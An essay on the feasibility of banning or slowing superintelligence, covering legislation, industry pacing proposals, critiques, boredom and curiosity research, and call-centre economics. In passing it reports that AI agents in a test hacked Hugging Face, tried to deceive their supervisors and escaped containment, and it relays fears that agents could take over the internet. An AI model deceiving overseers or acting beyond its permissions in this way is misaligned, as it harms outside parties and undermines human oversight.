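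Legislators have moved towards a ban much less than the public has. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Burnham to support Sobel's bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to The Next Web, they come from several parties and include 15 former ministers. The signatories make up about one in twenty of the roughly 1,400 members of the two houses. Sobel counts more than 125 parliamentarians in a coalition organised by ControlAI, but its members ask for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is weaker than a ban.

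Some of this movement reflects organised campaigning more than spontaneous pressure from voters. ControlAI drafted the bill and published the letter. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked the group for its support when he asked ministers in January 2026 about an international moratorium on superintelligence (debate record, Parallel Parliament, 2026). This is ordinary lobbying, and it has made the subject much more prominent. The House of Commons scheduled its first debate on regulating advanced AI for 19 November 2026. According to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Cambrian News, 2026), the MP leading it planned to call for restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence" and binding rules for the most powerful systems.

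Many politicians who are worried about AI want something milder than a ban. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel himself chairs, asked for proportionate regulation and a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). In the United States, the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their bill, preferring "a more measured approach".

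Industry has far more money than the campaigners for a ban. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million for the 2026 elections. It opposes even state AI laws that are much weaker than a ban. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Neither organisation campaigns for a prohibition, so most of the political money is spent on influencing how to regulate AI that companies will keep building.

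The Sanders-Casar bill appeared six weeks before the midterm elections of November 2026. By then AI had become a campaign issue, and several possible presidential candidates for 2028 had published plans to regulate it. Fortune reports that Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced one, and that Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster implementation of a law on independent oversight of AI companies. These are signs that politicians see votes in regulating AI, but not yet in banning superintelligence. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to introduce it again.

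### Objections to a ban

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who led AI research at Meta for many years, compares banning superintelligence with banning jet engines in 1920. Nobody had built a jet engine then, so legislators could not have known which designs were dangerous or how engineers would make them safe. A ban might also have deprived the world of cheap air travel. On this view, people learn to make a technology safe by building it and correcting its faults, which a ban prevents.

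Supporters of a ban accept that engineers can make most technologies safer by learning from failures. Engineers could learn from a jet engine that exploded because the explosion killed at most a few people. If the first superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the design. The comparison with jet engines therefore works only if humanity would survive the early failures of superintelligence, which is the main point in dispute.

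Legislators have sometimes set limits before a technology arrived. In a Lords debate on superintelligence transcribed by Westminster Brief, one speaker recalled Baroness Warnock's committee on fertility treatment and embryo research, whose 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory came before scientists could grow them that long. This is evidence that people can regulate in advance, but a number of days is easier to specify than superintelligence, so the example does not show that legislators would know what to prohibit.

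That second claim is harder to answer. The phrase "most domains or tasks" does not specify which humans an AI has to outperform. A model might outperform an average adult at most cognitive tasks long before it outperformed the best specialists. The British definition avoids this comparison, but its terms are also open to dispute. Cambrian News reports that AI agents have already breached government systems in Australia and the United States. A prosecutor could argue that such an agent had "circumvented" the authorities, and a defendant could reply that one breach is not serious damage to national security.

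Drafters can make a ban clearer by prohibiting something that comes earlier in development and is easier to measure, such as training runs above a certain size. But such a limit will also prohibit some harmless systems, and developers may find ways to build a dangerous one below it. A test for dangerous abilities targets the harm more precisely, but regulators can apply it only after somebody has built the system. The Sanders-Casar bill is meant to combine both approaches. Casar says it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had already tried to deceive their supervisors, so this part of the bill, read literally, could cover existing systems, although Casar says he does not want to pause all AI.

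Another objection is that a ban would drive the work underground, where nobody could supervise it. This is somewhat persuasive for research, which small groups can do quietly, but less so for frontier training, since a secret project would need thousands of chips, a large supply of electricity and skilled people willing to risk prison. The British draft would also require large suppliers of AI computing to record their customers, and would protect employees who reported offences. Moving abroad would be easier than hiding, because the draft does not apply to work carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom. A company could leave and continue legally unless other countries had adopted the same ban.

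Critics also worry about how much power a ban would give governments, and ControlAI's draft gives them reason to. Under the draft, a minister could order a company to stop work for six months even if it had broken no law, and could keep renewing the order while the risk persisted. Inspectors could enter business premises, test any AI system there and forbid its owner to record the test. Ministers could also add to the list of forbidden skills with Parliament's approval. A government might be able to use these powers to control a company for other reasons.

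The draft contains some protections. Inspectors could not enter private homes, a minister would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing an order, and the prohibitions would bind the government as well as companies. A ban that exempted the state would give it a monopoly on the most dangerous systems. Supporters also note that AI companies already make decisions that affect everyone with little public oversight. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI "is less regulated than the average food truck", Common Dreams reports. This is a good argument for regulation, but licensing and inspection would also address the lack of oversight. To justify criminal penalties and emergency powers on this scale, supporters have to show that superintelligence is dangerous enough to forbid and that milder rules would not prevent it.

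## The view that AI can be slowed but not stopped

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees with supporters of a ban that AI could do catastrophic harm, and with determinists that the world will not stop building it. He wants governments to limit how fast companies make AI more capable. Much of the industry has moved towards his position. On 12 September 2026, in the space of nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

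In November Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a stop or a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. The last two are reasons not to want a ban, so only the first bears on whether a ban would work, and it depends on those states refusing to join. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, so he evidently thinks one company can stop, though he doubts that everyone would.

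### Why he wants to slow down now

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense then because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Studying them to learn how to align powerful AI, or make it pursue what its makers intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do sometimes deceive and cheat, so researchers can examine how this happens and test remedies. He believes that an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

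Two developments in the summer of 2026 convinced Amodei that the work needed more time. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The second was that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers and keeping control of them.

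If he is right that researchers learn most from models that are nearly dangerous, the best time to slow down is also when companies have the most money invested and the most to gain by carrying on. A pause in 2023 would have taught researchers less, but companies would have resisted it much less.

### From an open letter to a proposed law

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked only for help in developing the tools to slow down. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*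 sums up their argument that no company or country can slow AI down alone. Someone who considered a slowdown premature could still sign, so the letter is good evidence of worry inside the companies but weaker evidence of support for any particular limit.

Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

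Washington's first response was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord is about AI in general, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for the technology. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including internal controls, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

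Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments compulsory. Basu sums up the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves. A company could pass every audit without slowing the development of its models. Amodei signed, but told reporters that it was only "a start".

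In November he proposed five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

1. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even training inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
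3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
5. The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

For the fifth principle, Amodei had considered capping the compute that companies use for capabilities research. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, he now prefers to have an agency block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. This approach rewards companies for making their models safer, which a compute cap does not. But the agency would have to judge how safe a model is, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that.

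OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They want companies to share limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and to raise those limits only after proving that their safeguards work. Parekh notes that they give no role to government and name no one to enforce the limits.

Congress may be more receptive in 2027, since Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and say that AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passes. As of early December, no part of Amodei's framework was law.

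### How much time a speed limit would gain

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that a company can use extra time well.

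The time gained so far is short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A 14-day wait would delay these by about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low.

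Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants companies to stop altogether, calculated the total delay if Anthropic waited 14 days for each new generation of models. He assumed that six more generations separate the company from an AI it could no longer control, and that nothing improves during each wait. The waits would total 84 days, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers trivial when the company could abandon the project instead. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

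That would be close to the year or two that Amodei wants, but the assumption that nothing improves is too generous. The rule forbids only the use of the new model, so developers can keep using the previous one, which makes Lifland's lower estimates more plausible. Most of the delay would therefore have to come from the fifth principle, for which Amodei has not proposed a number.

### If a speed limit is possible, why not a ban?

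A government that can enforce Amodei's principles could enforce much of a ban. Parekh says the power to block training is close to a licensing system, and the Sanders-Casar bill includes a similar system alongside its permanent prohibition. If nobody ever learned to control a superintelligence, an agency that strictly applied Amodei's fifth principle would never allow one. Governments have already held back AI companies. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that the authorities forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions on access are easier to impose than a limit on research, but they make it hard to argue that the law cannot restrain American companies.

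Amodei's best answer about companies outside the United States is that a country that is ahead can slow down for a while and still be ahead. No lead is long enough for a ban with no end date, so a temporary slowdown can be feasible without China's agreement when a ban is not. He would preserve the American lead by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres, protecting models from theft, and cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one.

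The size of the American lead over China limits this answer. If the lead is still roughly the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, the United States could slow down for two years without falling behind only if other measures delayed Chinese developers by another eighteen months. Export controls might achieve this, and slower American progress would also leave China with less to copy. But Amodei's plan depends on a lead that nobody can measure precisely, and the slowdown would use up that lead.

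Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last, so the United States would need an agreement with China anyway. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as competition with China required. A failed attempt would use up some of the American lead. Amodei's plan avoids that loss, but it gives China less evidence that the United States would accept real limits.

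The opposite challenge is that if nobody can force rivals to stop, nobody can force them to slow down either. Amodei concedes this for voluntary commitments. He recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days but has adopted a wait of only 14 days himself, and he wrote that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, so he wants a law. Companies would also have less reason to break a speed limit than a ban, because they could still develop and sell better models. Small violations would do less damage too. If a company waited 80 days instead of 90, the public would lose ten days of preparation, whereas one superintelligence built in secret could defeat the purpose of a ban.

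This makes a speed limit easier to sustain, but the limit would not prevent superintelligence unless it eventually became a prohibition. A speed limit is enough for someone who expects safety research to succeed within a year or two, but someone who expects it to take twenty years needs an agreement that halts development. Such an agreement is not much easier to reach just because a short slowdown is.

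### Whom the rules would protect

David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argues that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, answer that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, particularly those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. Amodei could also reply that his principles cover frontier models, though whether small companies would escape the costs depends on how legislators define the frontier.

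The political scientist Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, wants more regulation than Amodei does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already follows the practices it wants to impose on others. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went ahead in November. By contrast, Altman said in September that OpenAI would postpone its listing until it could make safety decisions confidently, though Basu reports that OpenAI was then seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

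Karpf's most specific objection is that evaluators invited by Anthropic would lack the power of the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compared them. Banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can punish them. Pay is also a problem. If Anthropic's investors pay evaluators as much as the company's engineers earn, the evaluators' independence is doubtful, and if evaluators earn much less, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

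The November essay answers part of this criticism. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and proposed that the law require evaluators at every frontier company. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stronger rules, and that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and courts would be unlikely to ask for this. Who pays the evaluators remains an open question.

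The charge of capture is stronger against some of the principles than others. Compulsory audits favour large companies for the reason Sacks gives. A waiting period hurts the leader most, since competitors can use the time to catch up. A limit on how fast each company may improve would tend to preserve the existing ranking, while a limit on the level anyone may reach, such as Altman and Brockman propose, would let weaker companies catch up. In September Amodei presented slowing down together as a way for companies to do so "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which he considered a benefit. Legislators therefore have good reason to check which kind of limit a company is asking for, even if they share its fears.

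### Resilience as an alternative to limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also think that nobody can keep powerful AI from spreading, but they expect its effects to arrive gradually even without a legal speed limit. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the even slower adoption of those products by organisations. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. If AI follows this pattern, societies will have time to adjust.

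They oppose non-proliferation, their term for policies that restrict who can build or obtain powerful models. One of their reasons is that falling costs bring the technology within reach of more and more people, which is also the problem that Bostrom's conjecture raises for a ban. Restrictions would also leave a few companies in charge of the technology, and a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone who depended on it.

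Narayanan and Kapoor would instead make society more resilient, so that it can withstand misuse and recover from accidents. Because a model has no way to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email filters and web browsers for defence. Similar reasoning favours finding software flaws before attackers do and strengthening defences against disease. These measures would be useful even if a ban or a limit on the pace of AI development failed.

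Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restrictions is strongest for capabilities that are a year or two old, which many developers can reproduce. It is weaker at the frontier, where few companies can afford to compete and slowing them would give everyone else more time to prepare. The two approaches are therefore more compatible than they look, although Narayanan and Kapoor would object to an agency that decides who may train a model.

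Narayanan and Kapoor's view also depends on how capable AI becomes. In a September 2025 follow-up, they wrote that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. Two months later, in a joint article with forecasters from the AI Futures Project, they agreed that a sufficiently general and capable AI would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it soon. The Hugging Face incident also challenges their view, because the agents harmed an outside company during a test, before any customer had adopted them. For such cases, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend established engineering methods, such as giving a system only the permissions it needs and building in automatic shut-offs. OpenAI's containment failed in that test, so developers have to either apply these methods much better or slow down until they can.

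## Whether boredom and curiosity keep technology moving

Amodei, his critics, and Barnett and colleagues argue mostly about money and rivalry. In everyday conversation, people often argue instead from boredom, saying that humans cannot sit still and so will keep inventing even if the law forbids it. This argument treats three claims as one: that people cannot bear inactivity, that researchers build things because the problem absorbs them, and that people automate work because it is dull. Each claim needs its own evidence. Even if all three are true, these motives may not be strong enough to produce a frontier model despite a ban.

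### Electric shocks in an empty room

The best-known evidence that people cannot bear inactivity comes from *Just think* by Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014). In several of their eleven studies, they left people alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, without phones or anything to write with, and asked them to entertain themselves with their thoughts. In one study, they gave students a sample electric shock, then left them for 15 minutes with a button that would repeat it. Of the 42 students who had said they would pay to avoid another shock, 18 (12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women) shocked themselves at least once. One man pressed the button 190 times.

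Wilson and colleagues concluded that most people would rather do something unpleasant than nothing. In *Is thinking really aversive?*, Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) examined the same data and disagreed. Most of the 42 students never pressed the button, and only about one in six pressed it more than twice. On average, the students found thinking somewhat enjoyable and the shock barely unpleasant. When the experimenters asked the 18 who had pressed the button why, 14 mentioned curiosity about the shock and four mentioned boredom. In their reply, *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) wrote that they too had expected people to enjoy their thoughts, but had changed their minds as the data came in.

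Two replication projects, in 2018 and 2023, reported successful replications of the paper by Wilson and colleagues. The shock result also holds up. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) describes four experiments with 254 people, in which researchers adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful. In the first experiment, 62 of 70 people shocked themselves. They could choose a weaker shock, a stronger one, the familiar one or a random one, and most tried all four. Someone who only wanted a distraction from thinking would have kept to the weakest. In the last experiment, 59% shocked themselves, and prompts for pleasant thoughts made no significant difference. People also shocked themselves most often in the first few minutes, before they had much time to get bored.

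The finding is solid, but curiosity explains it better than an inability to sit still. Curiosity doesn't fully explain it either, since Eder and colleagues found no preference for the random button, which should have appealed most to a curious person.

### Opening what one expects to regret

Hsee and Ruan (2016) tested curiosity in *The Pandora Effect*. They had 54 students wait in a room with ten trick pens, supposedly left over from another experiment, some of which gave a shock of about 60 volts. Coloured stickers showed half the students which pens gave shocks, while the other half knew only that some did. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, the informed students clicked about three pens on average and the uninformed ones about five. In another experiment, students faced 48 buttons that played either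 running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. They clicked about 39 when most buttons didn't identify their sound and about 28 when most did, and the more they clicked, the worse they felt.

In *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (Chicago Booth Review, 2016), Hsee suggested that scientists might develop weapons of mass destruction partly to satisfy their curiosity. Weapons development differs greatly from the pen experiment, in which students risked a moment of pain, paid nothing for the pens, and faced no threat of prison. Another experiment also counts against the idea that curiosity is irresistible, because people uncovered fewer pictures of insects when Hsee and Ruan first asked them to predict how they would feel.

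Still, the result is a warning for anyone drafting a ban. A ban on training much larger models would leave open the question of what they could do, and some researchers would find that hard to accept.

### Whether boredom produces ideas

If boredom drives invention, bored people should have more or better ideas. Mann and Cadman (2014), in *Does Being Bored Make Us More Creative?*, had 40 people copy numbers out of a telephone directory for 15 minutes, then gave them three minutes to list uses for two polystyrene cups. The copying group listed more uses than 40 people who had skipped the copying, but raters did not judge their best ideas significantly more creative. The comparison was also uneven, because Mann and Cadman dropped anyone from the copying group who had not been bored or had not daydreamed, but did not screen the other group this way.

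*Exploring the Relation between State and Trait Boredom and Various Measures* (Nettinga et al., 2023) partly repeated this experiment and found the opposite, that bored people did worse. Its second experiment found no relation between boredom and creativity. *Why Being Bored Might Not Be a Bad Thing After All* (Park, Lim and Oh, 2019) had reported benefits of boredom from three experiments. Boredom might help only people who find their work too easy, which could explain the conflicting results. *Investigating the Relationship Between Boredom and Creativity* (2025) found this pattern among 119 German pupils in mathematics lessons, but on only one of three tasks.

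A broader review offers little evidence that boredom makes people more creative. Baas and colleagues (2008), in *A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research*, combined 102 results and found that people in a good mood were slightly more creative than people in a neutral one, while a bad mood made no significant difference. On the available evidence, boredom does not reliably produce even small ideas, though none of this work measures anything like the years of effort behind a new technology.

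### What builders say about their motives

Absorption in a problem is a more plausible motive for researchers than boredom. In *The Place of Science in Modern Civilisation*, the economist Thorstein Veblen (1906) called it idle curiosity, meaning attention to how things work that serves no practical end. He thought it was closely related to play and credited it with most of the growth of systematic knowledge.

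People who think scientists cannot resist a good problem usually quote the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In April 1954, at a government hearing on his security clearance, he said that when you see something "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and argue about its use only after you have succeeded (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). He was explaining why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had signed a statement that such a bomb "should never be produced" (*The Oppenheimer Case*, Time).

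The remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the United States committed itself to the hydrogen bomb more than a year before the design was "sweet". President Truman ordered work on it in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test. The physicist Hans Bethe testified that nobody had a workable design then and that Edward Teller had the crucial idea only in the spring of 1951 (Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Bethe had joined the work hoping to prove the bomb impossible, but once it looked possible, he felt that his country should have it first. The United States started the programme because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and the elegance of the later design helped win over scientists who might have resisted it.

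The New York Times reported in 2023 that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark when people asked why he worked on something potentially dangerous. In 2015 he had told The New Yorker that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". By 2023 he had stopped quoting Oppenheimer and had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, and in 2025 he backed the call to prohibit superintelligence. His curiosity gave way to concern about the consequences only after he had done the work. The motives of the AI company employees who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill are less clear, because they were still working in the industry they wanted to restrict. They may have stayed out of curiosity, for a good salary, or because they believed that a worried person does more good inside a company than outside it.

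Surveys of programmers cover more than a few famous people. Open-source software is a useful case because volunteers write much of it. *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 242 contributors, of whom 91% said they took part for fun and 93% to learn, but only 28% for pay. Almost three quarters of the contributors were unpaid, so the low figure for pay is unsurprising.

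People's stated motives are also an imperfect guide to how much work they do. Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, analysed 41 studies of contributors to open-source and similar projects. Motives such as enjoyment were no more closely related to the amount of work people did than pay, reputation and career prospects were. Enjoyment and similar motives were more closely related to the intention to keep contributing. They suggest that volunteers often lack the time to act on that intention, whereas employers set aside paid hours for the work. They found no sign that money reduces enjoyment. An AI company can therefore hire people who love the problem and pay them well, and a ban that removed their salaries would leave many of them still enthusiastic but with much less time to work on it.

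### Automating dull work

Tedium can prompt an invention, but the invention may not get built without money. In 1821 the English mathematician Charles Babbage was checking astronomical tables by hand and, by his own account, wished that steam could do the calculations. The British government spent about £17,000 on the calculating machine he proposed, then gave up in 1842, and he never finished it. The Science Museum in London built a working calculator from one of his later designs in 1991.

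Most people with dull jobs have less power to automate their work than Babbage had. A bored clerk may automate a spreadsheet, but the employer, who doesn't have to do the dull work, decides whether to buy a system that does the clerk's whole job. Dullness also doesn't explain what AI companies choose to automate. They have put enormous effort into automating programming, which nine in ten of the volunteers Gerosa and colleagues surveyed do for fun.

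### Boredom before the Industrial Revolution

Boredom alone cannot explain why economic growth became more than twenty times faster after 1820, because people were presumably just as easily bored before then. The Roman philosopher Seneca, quoted in *Same Same but Different*, wrote of people who find life empty because they do and see nothing new. Yet for most of history living standards hardly rose. In *The World Economy* (2001), the economic historian Angus Maddison put world output per person at $435 in the year 1000, $667 in 1820 and $5,709 in 1998, in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in prices. Growth averaged about 0.05% a year from 1000 to 1820 and 1.2% a year from 1820 to 1998.

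These figures are rough and understate early invention. The world's population almost quadrupled between 1000 and 1820, so total output grew about sixfold, and better farming and tools helped to feed the additional people. A determinist can also reply that inventions build on one another, so equally curious people would invent faster as they had more inventions to combine, and growth would speed up without any change in motives or laws.

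But accumulated knowledge does not explain why countries diverged once much of it was available to all of them. On Maddison's estimates, output per person in western Europe rose from about $1,200 in 1820 to $4,600 in 1950. In China it fell from $600 to under $450 over the same period, which included civil wars and foreign invasions. The difference has to come from things like peace, property, education, access to capital and what a society rewards, not from a loss of curiosity in China.

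Veblen thought that institutions also shape what people are curious about. In his account, the same idle curiosity produced myths in early societies, alchemy and astrology in the Middle Ages, and science once skilled industrial work became central to daily life. A ban would change institutions, so this history supports the idea that laws can redirect curiosity. But one statute may not be enough, because today's laws, universities and investors all reward technical progress, and a ban on one kind of AI would leave most of those rewards in place.

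### Other outlets

Boredom makes people want something different, but it does not determine what. In *On the Function of Boredom*, Bench and Lench (2013) argue that it prompts people to pursue other goals, such as going back to university or listening to the birds outside. *Eaten up by boredom* presents snacking as another escape. As *Contemporary myths on boredom* points out, a bored person needs a change, which need not be an invention. Someone who could no longer train frontier models could still turn to games, mathematics, biology and every permitted kind of AI.

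Curiosity is harder to redirect than boredom because it often fixes on one question. The students with the mystery pens wanted to know about those pens, and a crossword would not have satisfied that curiosity. A few researchers may feel the same way about superintelligence. But most scientists switch topics several times in a career as funding and fashions change. Many of the puzzles that attract people to AI, such as how a network represents what it has learned, can also be studied on small models that a ban would permit.

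### What curiosity can do without a data centre

A hobbyist's graphics card might sustain 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, which is fast for a home computer. At that rate, it would take about 317 years to reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, and over three thousand years to reach the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, which is ten times higher. Even a very enthusiastic hobbyist could not reach either limit with one such card, although the computation needed for any given capability keeps falling.

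Hobbyists could also pool their cards. Ten thousand such cards would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about twelve days if they shared the work perfectly. Home internet connections are far too slow for that, and a project with thousands of volunteers would be hard to hide. But better methods for training over slow connections would make pooling easier.

Curiosity matters more where the work is cheap. A researcher can think up a better algorithm at home and test it on a small model, and if the idea works, anyone with a data centre can use it. A hobbyist can also modify an open-weight model in a few evenings, with no investor and no hope of profit. A ban on frontier training would still limit what hobbyists had to work with, because they depend on companies to train the models.

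Frontier projects also need skilled people who are willing to join, and curiosity makes them easier to recruit. Oppenheimer's colleagues could find the physics of the hydrogen bomb absorbing without wanting the bomb itself. A government that secretly broke a ban could offer researchers a fascinating problem, legal protection and a patriotic reason to join, and it would need only a small fraction of the world's specialists to accept. A private company could offer the problem and the money but not the protection, so fewer people would take the risk. As AI does more of the research, both would need fewer curious people, so human researchers could do less to stop them by refusing.

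## What call centres show about the profit motive

Employers who replace call-centre agents with AI usually do so to save money, however dull the agents find the job. People who think a ban on AI is impossible often treat that motive as too strong for any law to restrain. Call centres are a good test of this because companies know roughly what each conversation costs and can already buy AI that handles many of them. The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, estimated that 86% of customer service representatives' tasks had high potential for automation (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that customer support would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*).

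Most call-centre jobs still exist. Worldwide call-centre employment in autumn 2026 was only 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' analysis of workforce data, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. Few laws prevented companies from replacing the remaining agents, so many companies must have had commercial reasons to keep them.

### When replacing an agent pays

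Suppose a company lets AI answer every call or message first. Each contact used to cost h, the price of an agent's time. The company now pays a for the AI, which resolves a share r of contacts and passes the rest to an agent at the old price. The AI also mishandles a share f of all contacts, for example by promising a refund that the company doesn't owe, and each mistake costs the company L on average. The cost of a contact therefore changes from h to a + (1 − r)·h + f·L, which gives:

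Saving per contact = r·h − a − f·L

Suppose a human agent costs $6 per contact, the AI costs $0.50, and the AI resolves 60% of contacts. If each mistake costs $40, the company gains $1.90 per contact when the AI mishandles 3% of them, breaks even at 7.75%, and loses $0.10 per contact at 8%. A company that overlooks a few mistakes in every hundred conversations can therefore lose money when it expected a good profit.

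The result also depends on whom the AI replaces. Rogelberg reports that call-centre workers in the Philippines earn about $243 to $1,948 a month, while the American average is about $2,866. The table below shows how the saving changes with a cheaper human agent or a better AI. In every row, the AI costs $0.50 per contact and a mistake costs $40.

| Situation | Agent's cost (h) | AI resolves (r) | AI mishandles (f) | Saving per contact |
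|---|---|---|---|---|
| American agent | $6 | 60% | 3% | $1.90 |
| American agent, more mistakes | $6 | 60% | 8% | −$0.10 |
| Cheaper agent abroad | $2 | 60% | 3% | −$0.50 |
| American agent, better AI | $6 | 80% | 2% | $3.50 |
| Cheaper agent abroad, better AI | $2 | 80% | 2% | $0.30 |

On these figures, a company would replace its American agents first and keep its agents abroad until the AI improved. The same desire for profit can lead a company to keep workers one year and replace them the next.

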